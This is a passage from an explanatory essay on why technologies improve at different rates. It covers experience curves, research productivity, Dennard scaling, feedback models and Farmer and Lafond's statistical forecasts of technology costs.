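The two laws are hard to separate because adding up production over time smooths out its fluctuations. If production grows by about 10% a year, with typical swings of 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative production swings by only about 2 points. On a logarithmic scale, cumulative production therefore rises almost in a straight line over time. Only a large and lasting change in production would make the two forecasts diverge, and such changes are rare in these data.

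The sample also favours both laws. Much of the database comes from published experience curves, and Lafond and colleagues began with technologies whose costs were clearly falling. By contrast, the cost of building coal-fired power stations in the United States fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010). Utilities kept building stations after 1970, so cumulative production cannot have caused the reversal. Pollution controls explain at least part of it.

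A technology as a whole may not follow Wright's law even when one part of it does. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) found in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, have not fallen in almost three decades. They suggest that bigger turbines produce cheaper electricity but are harder to install. They expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, because installation makes up more of the total as turbines get cheaper.

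### Nordhaus's objection

William Nordhaus argued in 2014 that researchers generally cannot use experience curves to separate learning from progress that would have happened anyway. He reasoned that costs may fall because of outside advances, such as better materials or machine tools. Lower prices also lead people to buy more, so falling costs can cause rising production rather than the other way round.

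Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer set out his model in two equations, one for the cost of a product and one for the quantity that people buy:

- Cost: c = c₀Z^(−b) exp(−at)
- Demand: Q = D₀c^(−ε) exp(dt)

Here a is the rate of outside progress, d is the growth in demand that has nothing to do with price, and ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. The model assumes that price equals cost and that producers meet demand. If everything grows exponentially, an analyst who plots cost against cumulative production will measure not b but

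(a + bd) / (d + εa)

Suppose that manufacturers learn nothing from making a product, so b is zero. Outside progress cuts the cost by 3% a year, each 1% fall in price raises sales by 1%, and demand also grows by 6% a year for other reasons. Production then grows by 9% a year. An analyst would find a slope of 3/9 and conclude that cost falls by about 21% with each doubling. This would look like a strong experience curve, very close to the one for space launch, but a government that subsidised production to lower the cost would waste its money.

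When production grows smoothly and exponentially, the logarithm of cumulative production rises almost linearly with time, so adding a time trend to the analysis cannot reliably separate the effect of experience from that of other changes over time. In a 2006 study of renewable energy, Maya Papineau found that adding a time trend greatly reduced the apparent effect of experience.

### Evidence from wartime production

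Researchers can avoid both problems by studying wartime production. Between 1940 and 1942, American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold, and the armed forces ordered equipment because they needed it in battle, not because it had become cheaper. Production of many weapons then levelled off or fell, so experience and time were less closely correlated than in peacetime.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three datasets on this period. The most detailed has 152 monthly series of the labour needed to build particular aircraft, ships and vehicles, including 23 from Ford's archives. Another has early and late unit costs for 523 military products, partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The last has ten indices of contract prices for branches of the War Department. Across the three, they attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to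 experience and half to a time trend. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reports similar proportions.

This is probably the best evidence that production reduces costs, but the even split need not hold in other industries or periods. It is an average over products that responded very differently to experience, during a few years when production grew extraordinarily fast. In an industry where production grows more slowly, experience would accumulate more slowly and might contribute much less.

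It is also unclear which gains belong to experience and which to the time trend. Lessons that spread from one weapons factory to all the others would be counted in the time trend, although production caused them. If a factory bought new machinery to fill its orders, the gains would be counted as experience, although the workers had learned nothing. In a 2001 study of Liberty ships, the cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced during the war, Peter Thompson found that earlier work had largely overestimated learning because it undercounted investment in equipment.

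The researchers also had to estimate how much experience manufacturers had before the war. Manufacturers built 680 P-61 Black Widow fighters during the war, and the researchers assumed earlier experience equivalent to 136 aircraft, because prewar production of all kinds of planes was about one-fifth of wartime production. Firms also had less reason to economise than in an ordinary market, because the government could renegotiate contracts to limit their profits.

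### Research effort and harder ideas

Production is not the only input that has grown. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), looked at research instead. They start from a simple identity:

growth rate of performance = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures effort mostly as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, which gives an effective number of researchers. Research productivity is the percentage improvement per researcher. If it were constant, a fixed number of researchers would produce steady exponential growth, and doubling their number would double the growth rate.

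Transistor density on chips grew by about 35% a year for decades, but by the 2010s sustaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7% a year. Moore's law seems to have held only because of a large and growing research effort.

Crops and medicine show a similar pattern. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew by roughly 1.5% a year on average, while research productivity fell by about 5% a year, averaged over the four crops and two definitions of relevant research. Under the narrower definition, research effort on corn rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009. In medicine, research effort rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2015, while one measure of research productivity, annual US approvals of new drugs per unit of effort, fell to about a fifth of its 1970 level.

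The chip figures give a rule much like Sahal's. If research productivity falls by 7% a year while performance grows by 35%, each 1% gain in performance makes further gains about 0.2% harder. Research effort must then grow by 7% a year to keep the rate of improvement constant. If effort grew by only 3.5% a year, improvement would eventually settle at about half its old rate.

This rule assumes that the chip industry needed all the extra researchers, which doesn't follow from the identity, because measured research productivity has to fall whenever effort rises and the growth rate stays the same. Chip makers may have hired more researchers partly because a larger market offered more profit, and competitors may have duplicated each other's work. Nordhaus's problem of cause and effect also applies here. As the dispute over crop yields showed, research productivity declines less, or not at all,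 if progress is measured in absolute gains instead of percentages.

### Progress without growing inputs

Some technologies improve substantially in cost or performance without any commercial production. Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee studied 13 of them in *Rapid Improvements with No Commercial Production* (2015) and traced the gains to research that led to new materials, better manufacturing processes and smaller features.

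This is a serious problem for a strict reading of Wright's law, because a product with no commercial production provides very little experience to learn from. Laboratories do make prototypes, and the first few doublings of a tiny total come quickly, but counting prototypes as production experience stretches the idea a long way. The finding fits the research-effort model rather well.

*Quantitative Empirical Trends in Technical Performance* (Magee et al., 2016) compared improvement in technology domains with the number of patents granted in them each year. Performance kept improving exponentially even in domains where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the generalized Moore's law does not depend on research effort. They also report that the estimated improvement rates of their 1,757 domains are only weakly related to the number of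 patents in each.

That conclusion depends on how well patents measure effort. Patent counts correlate with research spending, but if ideas are getting harder to find, each patent may take more researchers than the last. A domain could then double its spending every decade while its yearly number of patents stayed flat. Bloom and his co-authors would predict steady improvement in such a domain, and so would Magee. A domain's patent count also leaves out research in other domains that it benefits from. The result is therefore evidence that a domain can keep improving at the same rate without exponentially more patents of its own, but it does not show that the domain could do so with a fixed number of researchers.

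### If the inputs stop growing

The competing views give similar forecasts while inputs grow exponentially and very different ones afterwards. Suppose the cost of the product in the earlier example has been falling by 8% a year, and its manufacturers then start making the same number of units every year. The table shows how fast the cost would fall from then on. The mixed case assumes that experience and a time trend each accounted for half of the original rate, as in the wartime average.

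| Cause of improvement | At the start | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time trend only | 8% a year | 8% a year | 8% a year |
| Half time trend, half experience | 8% a year | 5% a year | 5% a year |
| Experience only | 8% a year | 2% a year | 1% a year |

If experience is the only cause of improvement and annual production stays constant, improvement continues because cumulative production keeps growing. But each doubling of cumulative production takes twice as long as the one before, so cost no longer falls exponentially. If production stopped, improvement would stop too.

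In the research model, the equivalent case is a fixed number of researchers. With the chip figures, the growth rate after t years would be 35% / (1 + 0.07t), which falls to about 21% after ten years and 11% after thirty. Chips would still improve faster than most technologies do today. Funk and Magee's cases suggest that freezing production alone would slow progress less than Wright's law implies, provided research continued.

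Solar power may provide a test of the two forecasting methods. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that, at present growth rates, solar and wind would supply all of the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth must slow before then. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if costs follow their trend over time, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible deployment scenarios. They consider even that gap small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast, and regard the choice between the two methods as an open question.

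## Growth from recombination, miniaturization and feedback

Production and research spending improve a technology from outside. Exponential growth might also come from technology itself, since engineers combine old ideas into new ones, shrink components, and use today's machines to design better ones. Each of these can produce a constant percentage gain each year, but only under conditions that often don't hold. How much a technology benefits also depends on its design, which may be why chips improve much faster than power stations.

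### Combining old ideas

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, model inventions as combinations of earlier ones. The unit of their model is the operating idea, a way of using a natural effect. One such effect is that light striking the inside surface of a dense material at a shallow enough angle reflects back in. A glass fibre that carries light by this effect is an operating idea. Engineers have also used the effect in telecommunications, microscopy and fingerprinting.

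In each step of the model, every idea gets one chance on average to combine with another, so N ideas produce N/2 attempts. An attempt succeeds with probability P and adds one idea to the pool. The pool therefore multiplies by 1 + P/2 in each step, and its growth rate is

K = ln(1 + P/2)

If P is 0.25, K is 0.118. The pool grows by 12.5% per step and doubles about every six steps.

This growth needs a supply of basic ideas, the ones that first put a natural effect to use. If inventors could reuse basic ideas without limit, they could combine a with b, then combine the result with a again, and go on forever without inventing much. Basnet and Magee therefore let each invention use a basic idea only once. With n basic ideas, at most 2ⁿ − 1 ideas are then possible, which is 1,023 for ten basic ideas and about a million for twenty. The number of ideas follows an S-curve as it approaches this maximum.

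Each new basic idea doubles the ceiling, so one every six steps is enough to sustain the 12.5% growth. In the model, basic ideas come from science, which in turn needs instruments that come from technology. Basnet and Magee started their simulations with five basic ideas. The pool grew at a rate of about 0.12 when a 50% gain in scientific understanding was enough to produce a new basic idea, but at only 0.04 when it took a fivefold gain. In the slower case, growth kept stopping and restarting, which they compare with the centuries of halting progress before the late 1700s.

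For growth to be exponential, inventive effort must also grow with the pool of ideas. It does so here because every idea gets a chance in every step. If inventors starting with ten ideas made only five attempts in every step, they would have about 48 ideas after 30 steps instead of about 340. If they tried a fixed share of all possible pairs, growth would be faster than exponential, because doubling the pool roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Exponential growth therefore depends as much on an assumption about effort as on recombination. Basnet and Magee recognise that this assumption is critical and support it by citing the roughly exponential growth of patents, research spending and the number of graduate engineers.

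Their formula for the improvement rate of a domain J is

K_J = A_J × K / d_J

K is the growth rate of the whole pool and is the same for every domain. The interaction parameter d_J is the number of components affected by a change to one component, including that component. The scaling parameter A_J is the percentage gain in performance from a 1% change in the main design variable, such as the size of a part. If K is 0.118 and each step is a year, a domain with an A of 3 and a d of 1 improves by about 42% a year, while a domain with an A of 1 and a d of 3 improves by 4%. The first figure resembles Moore's law by coincidence, since P was chosen only for the simulation.

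Basnet and Magee argue that the formula could explain why measured rates run from 3% to 65% a year, a 22-fold range. They estimate that A is three or four times larger for chips than for technologies such as engines, and suggest that d might run from 1 to 6. Together, these differences allow an 18- to 24-fold range, but this is weak support for the formula because the upper limit of 6 for d is only a value they consider reasonable.

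The model offers a way to reconcile two findings about research effort. In the model, all domains draw on the same pool of ideas, so a domain can keep improving without more patents of its own, as long as inventors elsewhere keep adding to the pool. This relies on a strong assumption about spillovers, that each new idea is available to everyone immediately, with no delay from secrecy, distance or regulation.

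### Making things smaller

Halving the side of a square transistor cuts its area to a quarter, so four transistors fit where one did. A 30% cut in length is enough to double the density. Smaller transistors also switch faster. Basnet and Magee therefore estimate that the computations per second in a given volume rise with the inverse cube of the feature size, so a 10% cut in length raises performance by about 37%.

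Few technologies improve so much from a change in size. A blast furnace becomes more economical as it gets bigger, because its capacity depends on its volume and its cost mainly on its surface area. In a 1974 study that Basnet and Magee cite, Bela Gold found that doubling a furnace's capacity raised its cost by 60%, so capacity per dollar rose by only 25%.

Geometry multiplies engineers' progress in changing a length, but it does not explain why that progress continues at a steady rate. For density to double every two years, lengths must shrink by about 16% a year. This cannot go on forever, because a feature one micron wide would be about as narrow as an atom after 12 halvings, which would take 48 years at that pace.

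Packing in more transistors also creates a heat problem. In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed how to avoid it in a paper on transistors with dimensions of about a micron, which the National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reprints. Their solution, now known as Dennard scaling, was to lower the voltage in proportion to the length. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

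capacitance × voltage² × frequency

*Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) calculates the effect of shrinking transistors over one generation of chips. Their lengths, voltage and capacitance (the charge stored per volt) each fall by 30%, while their frequency rises by about 40%. The changes in capacitance and frequency cancel out, so power per transistor falls with the square of the voltage, to about half. A chip of the same size can then hold twice as many transistors and run them 40% faster without producing more heat.

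The table shows what happens if lengths shrink and frequency rises as planned but the voltage does not fall far enough.

| Change in voltage per generation | Power per transistor | Transistors per unit area | Heat per unit area |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30% (Dennard's rule) | about half | doubles | about the same |
| −15% | −28% | doubles | +45% |
| None | about the same | doubles | doubles |

The middle row is close to what happened. According to *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018), voltage fell by about 15% per generation rather than the required 30%. According to *A Compact Model of Silicon-Based Nanowire Field Effect Transistor for Circuit* (2014), the industry lowered the voltage only twice between 1973 and 1993, then lowered it with every generation until 2003, but still too slowly to follow the rule. Chips improved rapidly anyway because manufacturers could tolerate more heat for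 a while.

Dennard scaling ended because some of the quantities it depends on do not shrink with the transistor's length. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage. To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, designers have to lower the threshold too, but then more current leaks through when the transistor is off. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) identifies two practical limits: manufacturers found it hard to go below about one volt, and the insulating layer that controls the transistor leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. Simple circuits can run on as little as 0.2 volts, as *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) reports, but practical chips need a margin above the threshold to be fast and reliable.

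Accounts date the breakdown, which caused clock speeds to level off, to between 2004 and 2007. Intel cancelled two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004 because of the heat problem, according to *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025). Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors, partly by adopting new insulators such as hafnium oxide, but they had to leave parts of a chip switched off or run them more slowly. Density kept improving, but the speed gains that used to come with it mostly stopped.

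### Keeping to a schedule

Shared targets may explain why chip makers shrank transistors so regularly. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, coatings, materials and design software at the same time. A supplier that is two years early has no customers, and one that is two years late delays everyone else. An agreed date lets hundreds of firms coordinate their investments.

Dennard's rules helped because engineers could use them to work out what each generation of chips should look like. Bohr (2007) writes in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* that they became a roadmap for the industry. From the 1990s, chip makers also published formal roadmaps that listed the equipment and materials they would need and when. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* likewise describes Moore's law as a benchmark for the industry.

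Targets could have made progress steadier without making it faster. The schedule also changed. Bohr reports that the interval between generations was about three years in the 1970s and 1980s and later shortened to two. If each generation doubles density, a three-year interval means density grows only 26% a year. To double the transistors on a chip every two years in the 1970s and 1980s, manufacturers also needed bigger chips or tighter layouts.

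A target works only while suppliers believe they can meet it and physics allows them to. Chip makers still wanted higher clock speeds after 2004, but setting a schedule could not produce them. It is hard to tell how much the roadmaps contributed, because nobody can observe the same industry without them.

### When a technology improves itself

Computers help engineers design better computers, and precise machine tools make parts for more precise machine tools. A simple equation for this kind of feedback is

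dA/dt = kAᵖ

Here A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is its gain per year, and k is a constant that scales the gain. The exponent p measures how strongly the present level affects the next gain. If p is zero, the present level has no effect, and the technology gains the same amount every year. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kAᵖ⁻¹, which falls over time if p is below 1, stays constant if p is 1, and rises if p is above 1.

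The table starts each case at a level of 1 and a growth rate of 10% a year (k = 0.1).

| p | Level after 10 years | After 19 years | After 30 years | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 1.41 times as long |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 20 | the same |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | no value | 0.71 times as long |

The last case has no value after 30 years because it becomes infinite in year 20. Each doubling takes 29% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. For any p above 1, the equation gives infinity at

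t = A₀¹⁻ᵖ / (k(p − 1))

where A₀ is the starting level. No real technology can get there, so p must fall at some point before that date.

Feedback alone gives exponential growth only if p is exactly 1, and there is no obvious reason it should be. But growth with p close to 1 can look exponential for decades. With the same starting point, a p of 0.9 gives a level of 14 after thirty years, against 20 for a true exponential and 35 for a p of 1.1. Most records are so noisy that a forecaster could easily mistake one of these curves for another.

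Better tools make researchers more productive, which raises p, while the easiest improvements run out, which lowers it. In the chip figures from Bloom and his co-authors, each 1% gain in performance made further gains about 0.2% harder. For a fixed number of researchers, that gives a p of about 0.8. These figures already include the help that chip designers got from faster computers. If the measurements are right, that help was too weak to sustain exponential growth, so the industry had to keep hiring more researchers.

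Performance data alone is not enough to determine how strong the feedback is. The curve that Nagy and his co-authors fitted to computing is a solution of the same equation with p equal to 1 − λ, so their negative values of λ imply a p above 1. But research effort was growing throughout, and growing effort can bend a curve upwards even when feedback is weak. Evidence on AI systems that help to develop their successors is hard to interpret for the same reason.

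Feedback also weakens when the technology speeds up only part of the work, just as extra cores cannot speed up the steps of a program that must run in order. If building and testing prototypes takes a third of a project's time, and faster computers don't shorten that third, they can make the whole project at most three times as fast.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil's 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* makes the best-known argument from feedback. He concludes that technological progress is exponential and that its growth rate is itself rising. His argument has roughly four premises:

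1. Each stage of technology provides better tools for creating the next.
2. A technology that becomes more useful attracts more resources, which speed it up further.
3. When one method reaches its limits, a new one takes over.
4. This applies to technological evolution in general, as it does to biological evolution.

The first premise is true of computing, but the strength of the effect matters. Kurzweil's equations assume that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that the yearly gain in knowledge is proportional to computing power. This is the feedback equation with p set to 1, so exponential growth follows directly from the assumptions. The chip data suggest that p is less than 1.

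His growth rate rises because the second premise adds exponentially growing resources to growth that is already exponential. Chip research did attract many more people, but they only kept the growth rate roughly constant. Such growth in effort also has to end eventually. If spending on chip research grew by 7% a year in an economy that grew by 3%, its share of the economy would increase tenfold about every 60 years.

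The third premise has held up well in computing, which has a history of jumping from one technology to another. However, a sample limited to technologies with long exponential records will mostly contain cases where a replacement arrived. Coal power is a counterexample. In a history of coal power's costs, McNerney and colleagues report that American plants turned less than 3% of the fuel's energy into electricity in the 1880s and about a third by the 1960s. Average efficiency then stayed at 32–34% for about fifty years. Typical designs have a theoretical limit of about 46%, and going further would require materials that withstand higher temperatures and pressures at a price utilities would pay.

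The fourth premise is the weakest. Even if technology as a whole accelerates, it doesn't follow that any particular technology does. For example, nuclear electricity became more expensive while chips became cheaper. Kurzweil's argument is a reasonable account of why computing improved for so long, but it gives no way to calculate the rate of improvement for anything else.

### Why interacting components slow improvement

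Some designs are harder to improve than others. Basnet and Magee took the role of d in their formula from *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009), which models innovation as trial and error. In this model, a product consists of components, each with its own cost. A component can be a part or a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room, which a factory might do with a forklift or a conveyor belt.

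An inventor picks a component at random and tries a new version. This also changes the costs of the other components that depend on it, so that d components get new random costs. The inventor keeps the change only if the total cost of those d components falls. After many attempts, the cost of the whole product is proportional to

attempts^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component.

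The reason is easiest to see when γ is 1, so low costs are as likely to come up as high ones. If d is also 1, a component whose cost has halved is half as likely to improve on the next attempt, because half as many possible costs are lower than its current one. If d is 3, an attempt succeeds only if three new costs add up to less than the old total. Halving that total cuts the chance of success to an eighth (½ × ½ × ½), so the next halving takes about eight times as many attempts as the last.

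The table shows the share of the original cost that remains, with γ = 1. It compares a modular design, where each component can change on its own, with an entangled one, where every change affects three components.

| Increase in total attempts | Modular design (d = 1) | Entangled design (d = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50% | 79% |
| 10-fold | 10% | 46% |
| 1,000-fold | 0.1% | 10% |

The modular product needs ten times as many attempts to become ten times cheaper, while the entangled one needs a thousand times as many. The 79% in the first row is close to a typical experience curve, in which cost falls to 80% of its previous level with each doubling of production. The model therefore gives Wright's law if the number of attempts is proportional to the number of units made.

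Cost falls exponentially over time only if the total number of attempts grows exponentially, as production must in Wright's law. If that total grows by 12.5% a year, the cost of the modular product falls by 11% a year and that of the entangled product by about 4%.

In real products, some components have more connections than others. The component that is hardest to improve eventually accounts for most of the cost and determines how fast the whole product improves. When McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with a single bottleneck, costs barely changed for long periods and then dropped suddenly. Designs with several equally bad bottlenecks improved more smoothly because their separate drops averaged out. Bottlenecks could be one cause of the uneven progress in electronic components.

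Physics partly determines how modular a design can be. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, draw on the engineer Daniel Whitney's comparison of chips with machines that handle large amounts of power. A chip processes information at very low power, so its designers can isolate components from one another. In a power system, engineers have to match connected parts to transfer energy efficiently and deal with side effects such as heat. Limits on weight and size often force them to give one part several jobs.

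The same paper tests whether interactions slow improvement in 27 domains. Diagrams of the links between components exist for very few products, so Basnet and Magee used patents instead. After reading 60 patents, they chose six word stems that often signal interactions, including "prevent", "undesir" and "overcom", and counted them in about 100 highly cited patents per domain. Aircraft and electric power transmission had the highest counts relative to text length, while CT and MRI scanners were among the lowest.

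Improvement rates had a correlation of 0.56 with the inverse of the word count, as the theory predicts. If the relationship is linear, the word count accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates. This gives the theory some support, but word counts are a crude measure of interactions. Patents in slow-moving domains might mention failures more often for other reasons, such as stricter safety requirements. The study also excluded genome sequencing because chemical formulas in the patents distorted the count.

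The model assumes random trials and a fixed pattern of connections, but engineers learn from failed attempts and sometimes redesign a product to make it more modular. Nobody has a good independent measure of γ, and the value of d depends on how finely one divides a product into components. The model plausibly explains why improvement rates differ, but it can't yet predict a new technology's rate from its blueprints.

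### Inputs that do not improve

Even a very modular technology will stop getting cheaper if it depends on an input whose cost does not fall. Suppose fuel makes up 40% of the cost of electricity from coal, and the cost of fuel per unit of electricity stays the same. Even if everything else became free, the electricity would still cost 40% of what it does now.

The slowdown begins long before the cost reaches that floor. If all the other costs fall by 10% a year, total cost falls as follows:

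| Year | Fuel | Other costs | Total | Fall over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 6.0% |
| 10 | 40 | 21 | 61 | 3.4% |
| 20 | 40 | 7 | 47 | 1.5% |
| 30 | 40 | 3 | 43 | 0.6% |

The total does not follow an exponential, even though every improving part of the technology follows one exactly. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that engineers were running out of ideas. The same arithmetic applies to an economy with slow sectors.

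If anything, the 40% share for fuel is too low. McNerney and colleagues found in their cost history that fuel usually made up 50–65% of the total cost, though from 1984 fuel and plant construction cost about the same. At 50–65%, the total cost could fall by a factor of at most 1.5 to 2.

Utilities can lower the floor by using less fuel for each unit of electricity. The cost of coal power fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970, and McNerney and colleagues attribute 55% of that fall to better efficiency. Raising efficiency further, from 33% to 43%, would cut fuel costs by only 23%. In the 40% example, that would raise the largest possible reduction from 2.5-fold to about 3.3-fold. Another tenfold gain in efficiency is impossible, because a plant that already converts a third of its fuel's energy into electricity could at most triple its output.

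## How much improvement rates differ across technologies

Improvement rates differ so much that a single typical rate for "technology" would be close to meaningless. Over ten years at their average past rates, ammonia would halve in cost, hard disks would become about 330 times cheaper, and nuclear electricity would nearly quadruple in cost. Some researchers have compared technologies by collecting cost records for a few dozen products, while others have used patents to estimate rates for almost every technology, including many whose rates nobody has measured.

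### Sixty-six cost records

Farmer and Lafond gathered yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies in chemistry, genomics, energy, computer hardware, consumer durables and food. Most of the records came from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, whose compilers mainly took what they could find. Farmer and Lafond set aside 13 technologies, including crude oil, petrol, cane sugar, corn and nuclear electricity, because their costs had not fallen significantly at the 10% level.

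| Technology | Years of data | Drift of cost | Yearly change in cost | Cost after 10 years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 20 | −0.58 | −44% | 0.3 |
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | −39% | 0.7 |
| Photovoltaics | 34 | −0.10 | −9.5% | 37 |
| Ammonia | 13 | −0.07 | −7% | 50 |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +0.13 | +14% | 367 |

Of the 53 improving technologies, 48 improve slowly, with drifts between −0.01 and −0.12, and ammonia is at the median. Photovoltaics are near the fast end of this slow group. The other five technologies are transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing, all with drifts of −0.36 or faster.

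That gap may partly come from the choice of records. Chemicals, plastics and metals make up 39 of the 53, and all the hardware comes from electronics. Much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, published just before the 1973 oil shock made the raw materials for plastics more expensive, so longer records might well show slower progress.

The ranking within the slow group doesn't mean much. A drift is an average of yearly changes, so its standard error is the typical yearly shock divided by the square root of the number of changes. For photovoltaics that is 0.15/√33, or about 0.026, so the underlying drift could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.15. This leaves it unclear whether photovoltaics improve faster than ammonia. Transistors clearly improve faster than the slow group, since their drift is −0.50 with a standard error of only 0.04.

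### How forecast errors grow

To test how well past rates predict later ones, Farmer and Lafond treated each technology as a random walk with its own drift µ and its own typical yearly shock K. They then made hindcasts from each year in a record. They estimated the drift by averaging the five most recent yearly changes in the logarithm of cost, and extended it over the years that followed. This average depends only on the first and last of the six costs, so if a price falls from 100 to 70 in five years, the estimated drift is ln(0.7)/5, or −0.071.

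The records allowed 6,391 such forecasts up to twenty years ahead. If the yearly shocks are independent, theory predicts that

expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The error is the difference between the actual and forecast logarithm of cost.

The τ in the bracket comes from future shocks, each of which adds K² to the expected squared error. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift. A drift estimated from m changes has a variance of K²/m, and the same error is repeated in every year of the forecast, so its contribution grows with the square of the horizon. With m equal to 5, the two sources contribute equally five years ahead, but drift error accounts for 80% of the expected squared error twenty years ahead.

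K also has to be estimated from the same few changes. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the estimated K so that they could pool steady technologies with erratic ones. On this scale, the uncertainty in K doubles the expected squared error when there are only five changes, but adds only about 7% when there are 33.

The real errors grew with the horizon much as the rule predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks are correlated, with one year of unusually fast progress tending to follow another. Some of this correlation may be an artefact of using yearly averages, which can make the steps of a random walk look correlated. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter, θ, that carries part of each year's shock into the next, and a θ of 0.63 reproduced the errors well.

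They chose that value to fit the errors, so the match in overall size proves little. The fit of a single value at nearly all horizons up to twenty years is more impressive. However, their estimate of θ from the individual cost records was only about 0.25, which is too low to explain the errors. Something else probably makes forecasts worse, perhaps occasional changes in the drift.

Such changes cannot be very common, because forecasts improved when Farmer and Lafond used more of the past, up to the 16 yearly cost changes they tested in detail. If drifts changed often, old data would have made the forecasts worse. A technology's rate therefore seems fairly persistent, even though rates differ widely between technologies. The one sign of a slowdown was that costs tended to come out higher than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, though few records are long enough to test this.

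Data on production would not have prevented most of the errors. When Lafond and colleagues made the same kind of forecasts with Wright's law, which uses production data, the errors were usually similar in size and direction to those from Moore's law.

### A forecast for solar panels

Farmer and Lafond used the method to forecast the price of photovoltaic modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. With a drift of −0.10, the central forecast for 2030, 17 years later, is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15 per watt in 2013 dollars.

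The forecast uses 33 yearly changes, so the bracket in the error rule is 17 + 17²/33, or about 25.8. Multiplying its square root by a K of 0.15 gives a standard deviation of 0.76, which correlated shocks raise to 1.03. Under the model, the 2030 price has about a two-in-three chance of being between 5 and 42 cents, and a 95% chance of being between 2 cents and $1.18.

The price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013 only if the forecast were off by at least 1.7, or 1.65 standard deviations, which has about a 5% chance of happening. If the shocks were independent, the chance would be only about 1%, so the correction for correlation matters most to someone worried about bad outcomes.

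The same calculation can compare two technologies. Suppose a rival source of power costs a third as much as solar and its cost stays constant. At a drift of −0.10, solar has an even chance of being cheaper after ln 3/0.10 years, or about 11. After twenty years, the chance is still only about 78%.

*What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021), a blog post on the patent research discussed below, suggests that such overtaking could explain sudden changes in the economy. Two competing technologies can each improve at a steady rate for decades, with little visible effect until the faster-improving one becomes clearly better and buyers switch within a few years.

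### Faster technologies are less predictable

The yearly shocks are larger in technologies that improve faster. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to the 53 technologies:

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (size of the drift)

It accounts for 87% of the variation in K. The researchers know of no reason to have expected this. They suggest that technology investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, as in financial markets, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations.

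On this line, a technology with ammonia's drift has a K of about 0.07, and one with transistors' drift has a K of about 0.40. (Transistors are actually steadier, with a K of 0.24.) If a forecaster has twenty yearly changes for each technology and looks ten years ahead, the basic error rule gives a typical error of a factor of about 1.3 for the slow technology and 4.7 for the fast one. The fast technology should still improve far more over those ten years, by a factor of almost 150, compared with 2 for the slow one.

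The 87% probably overstates this relationship, because five fast-improving technologies lie far from the other 48 and strongly influence a straight-line fit. When Farmer and Lafond fitted the logarithms instead, which reduces that influence, the figure fell to 73%.

The selection of technologies also helps produce the pattern. Milk and corn have the same drift, −0.02, but K is 0.02 for milk and 0.17 for corn. Milk passed the test for falling costs and corn failed it, because a slow decline is hard to detect in a noisy record. Among slowly improving technologies, the test therefore removes the noisy ones.

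Leaving out technologies that did not improve also makes the hindcasts a little too favourable. Farmer and Lafond applied the test for improvement to each complete record, so even their forecasts from early years cover only technologies that went on to improve. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out. The share of technologies that do not improve may also be much higher than 13 out of 66. In related work on more than a hundred minerals, Farmer and other collaborators found that every price changed by less than a factor of ten over a century.

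Changes in quality are another problem, as with the television sets mentioned earlier. If a product gets better each year, the fall in its price per unit understates how fast it is improving. Farmer and Lafond argue that cleaner data would probably make the forecasts more accurate. That seems plausible, but it doesn't correct the drifts already measured.

### From patents to improvement rates

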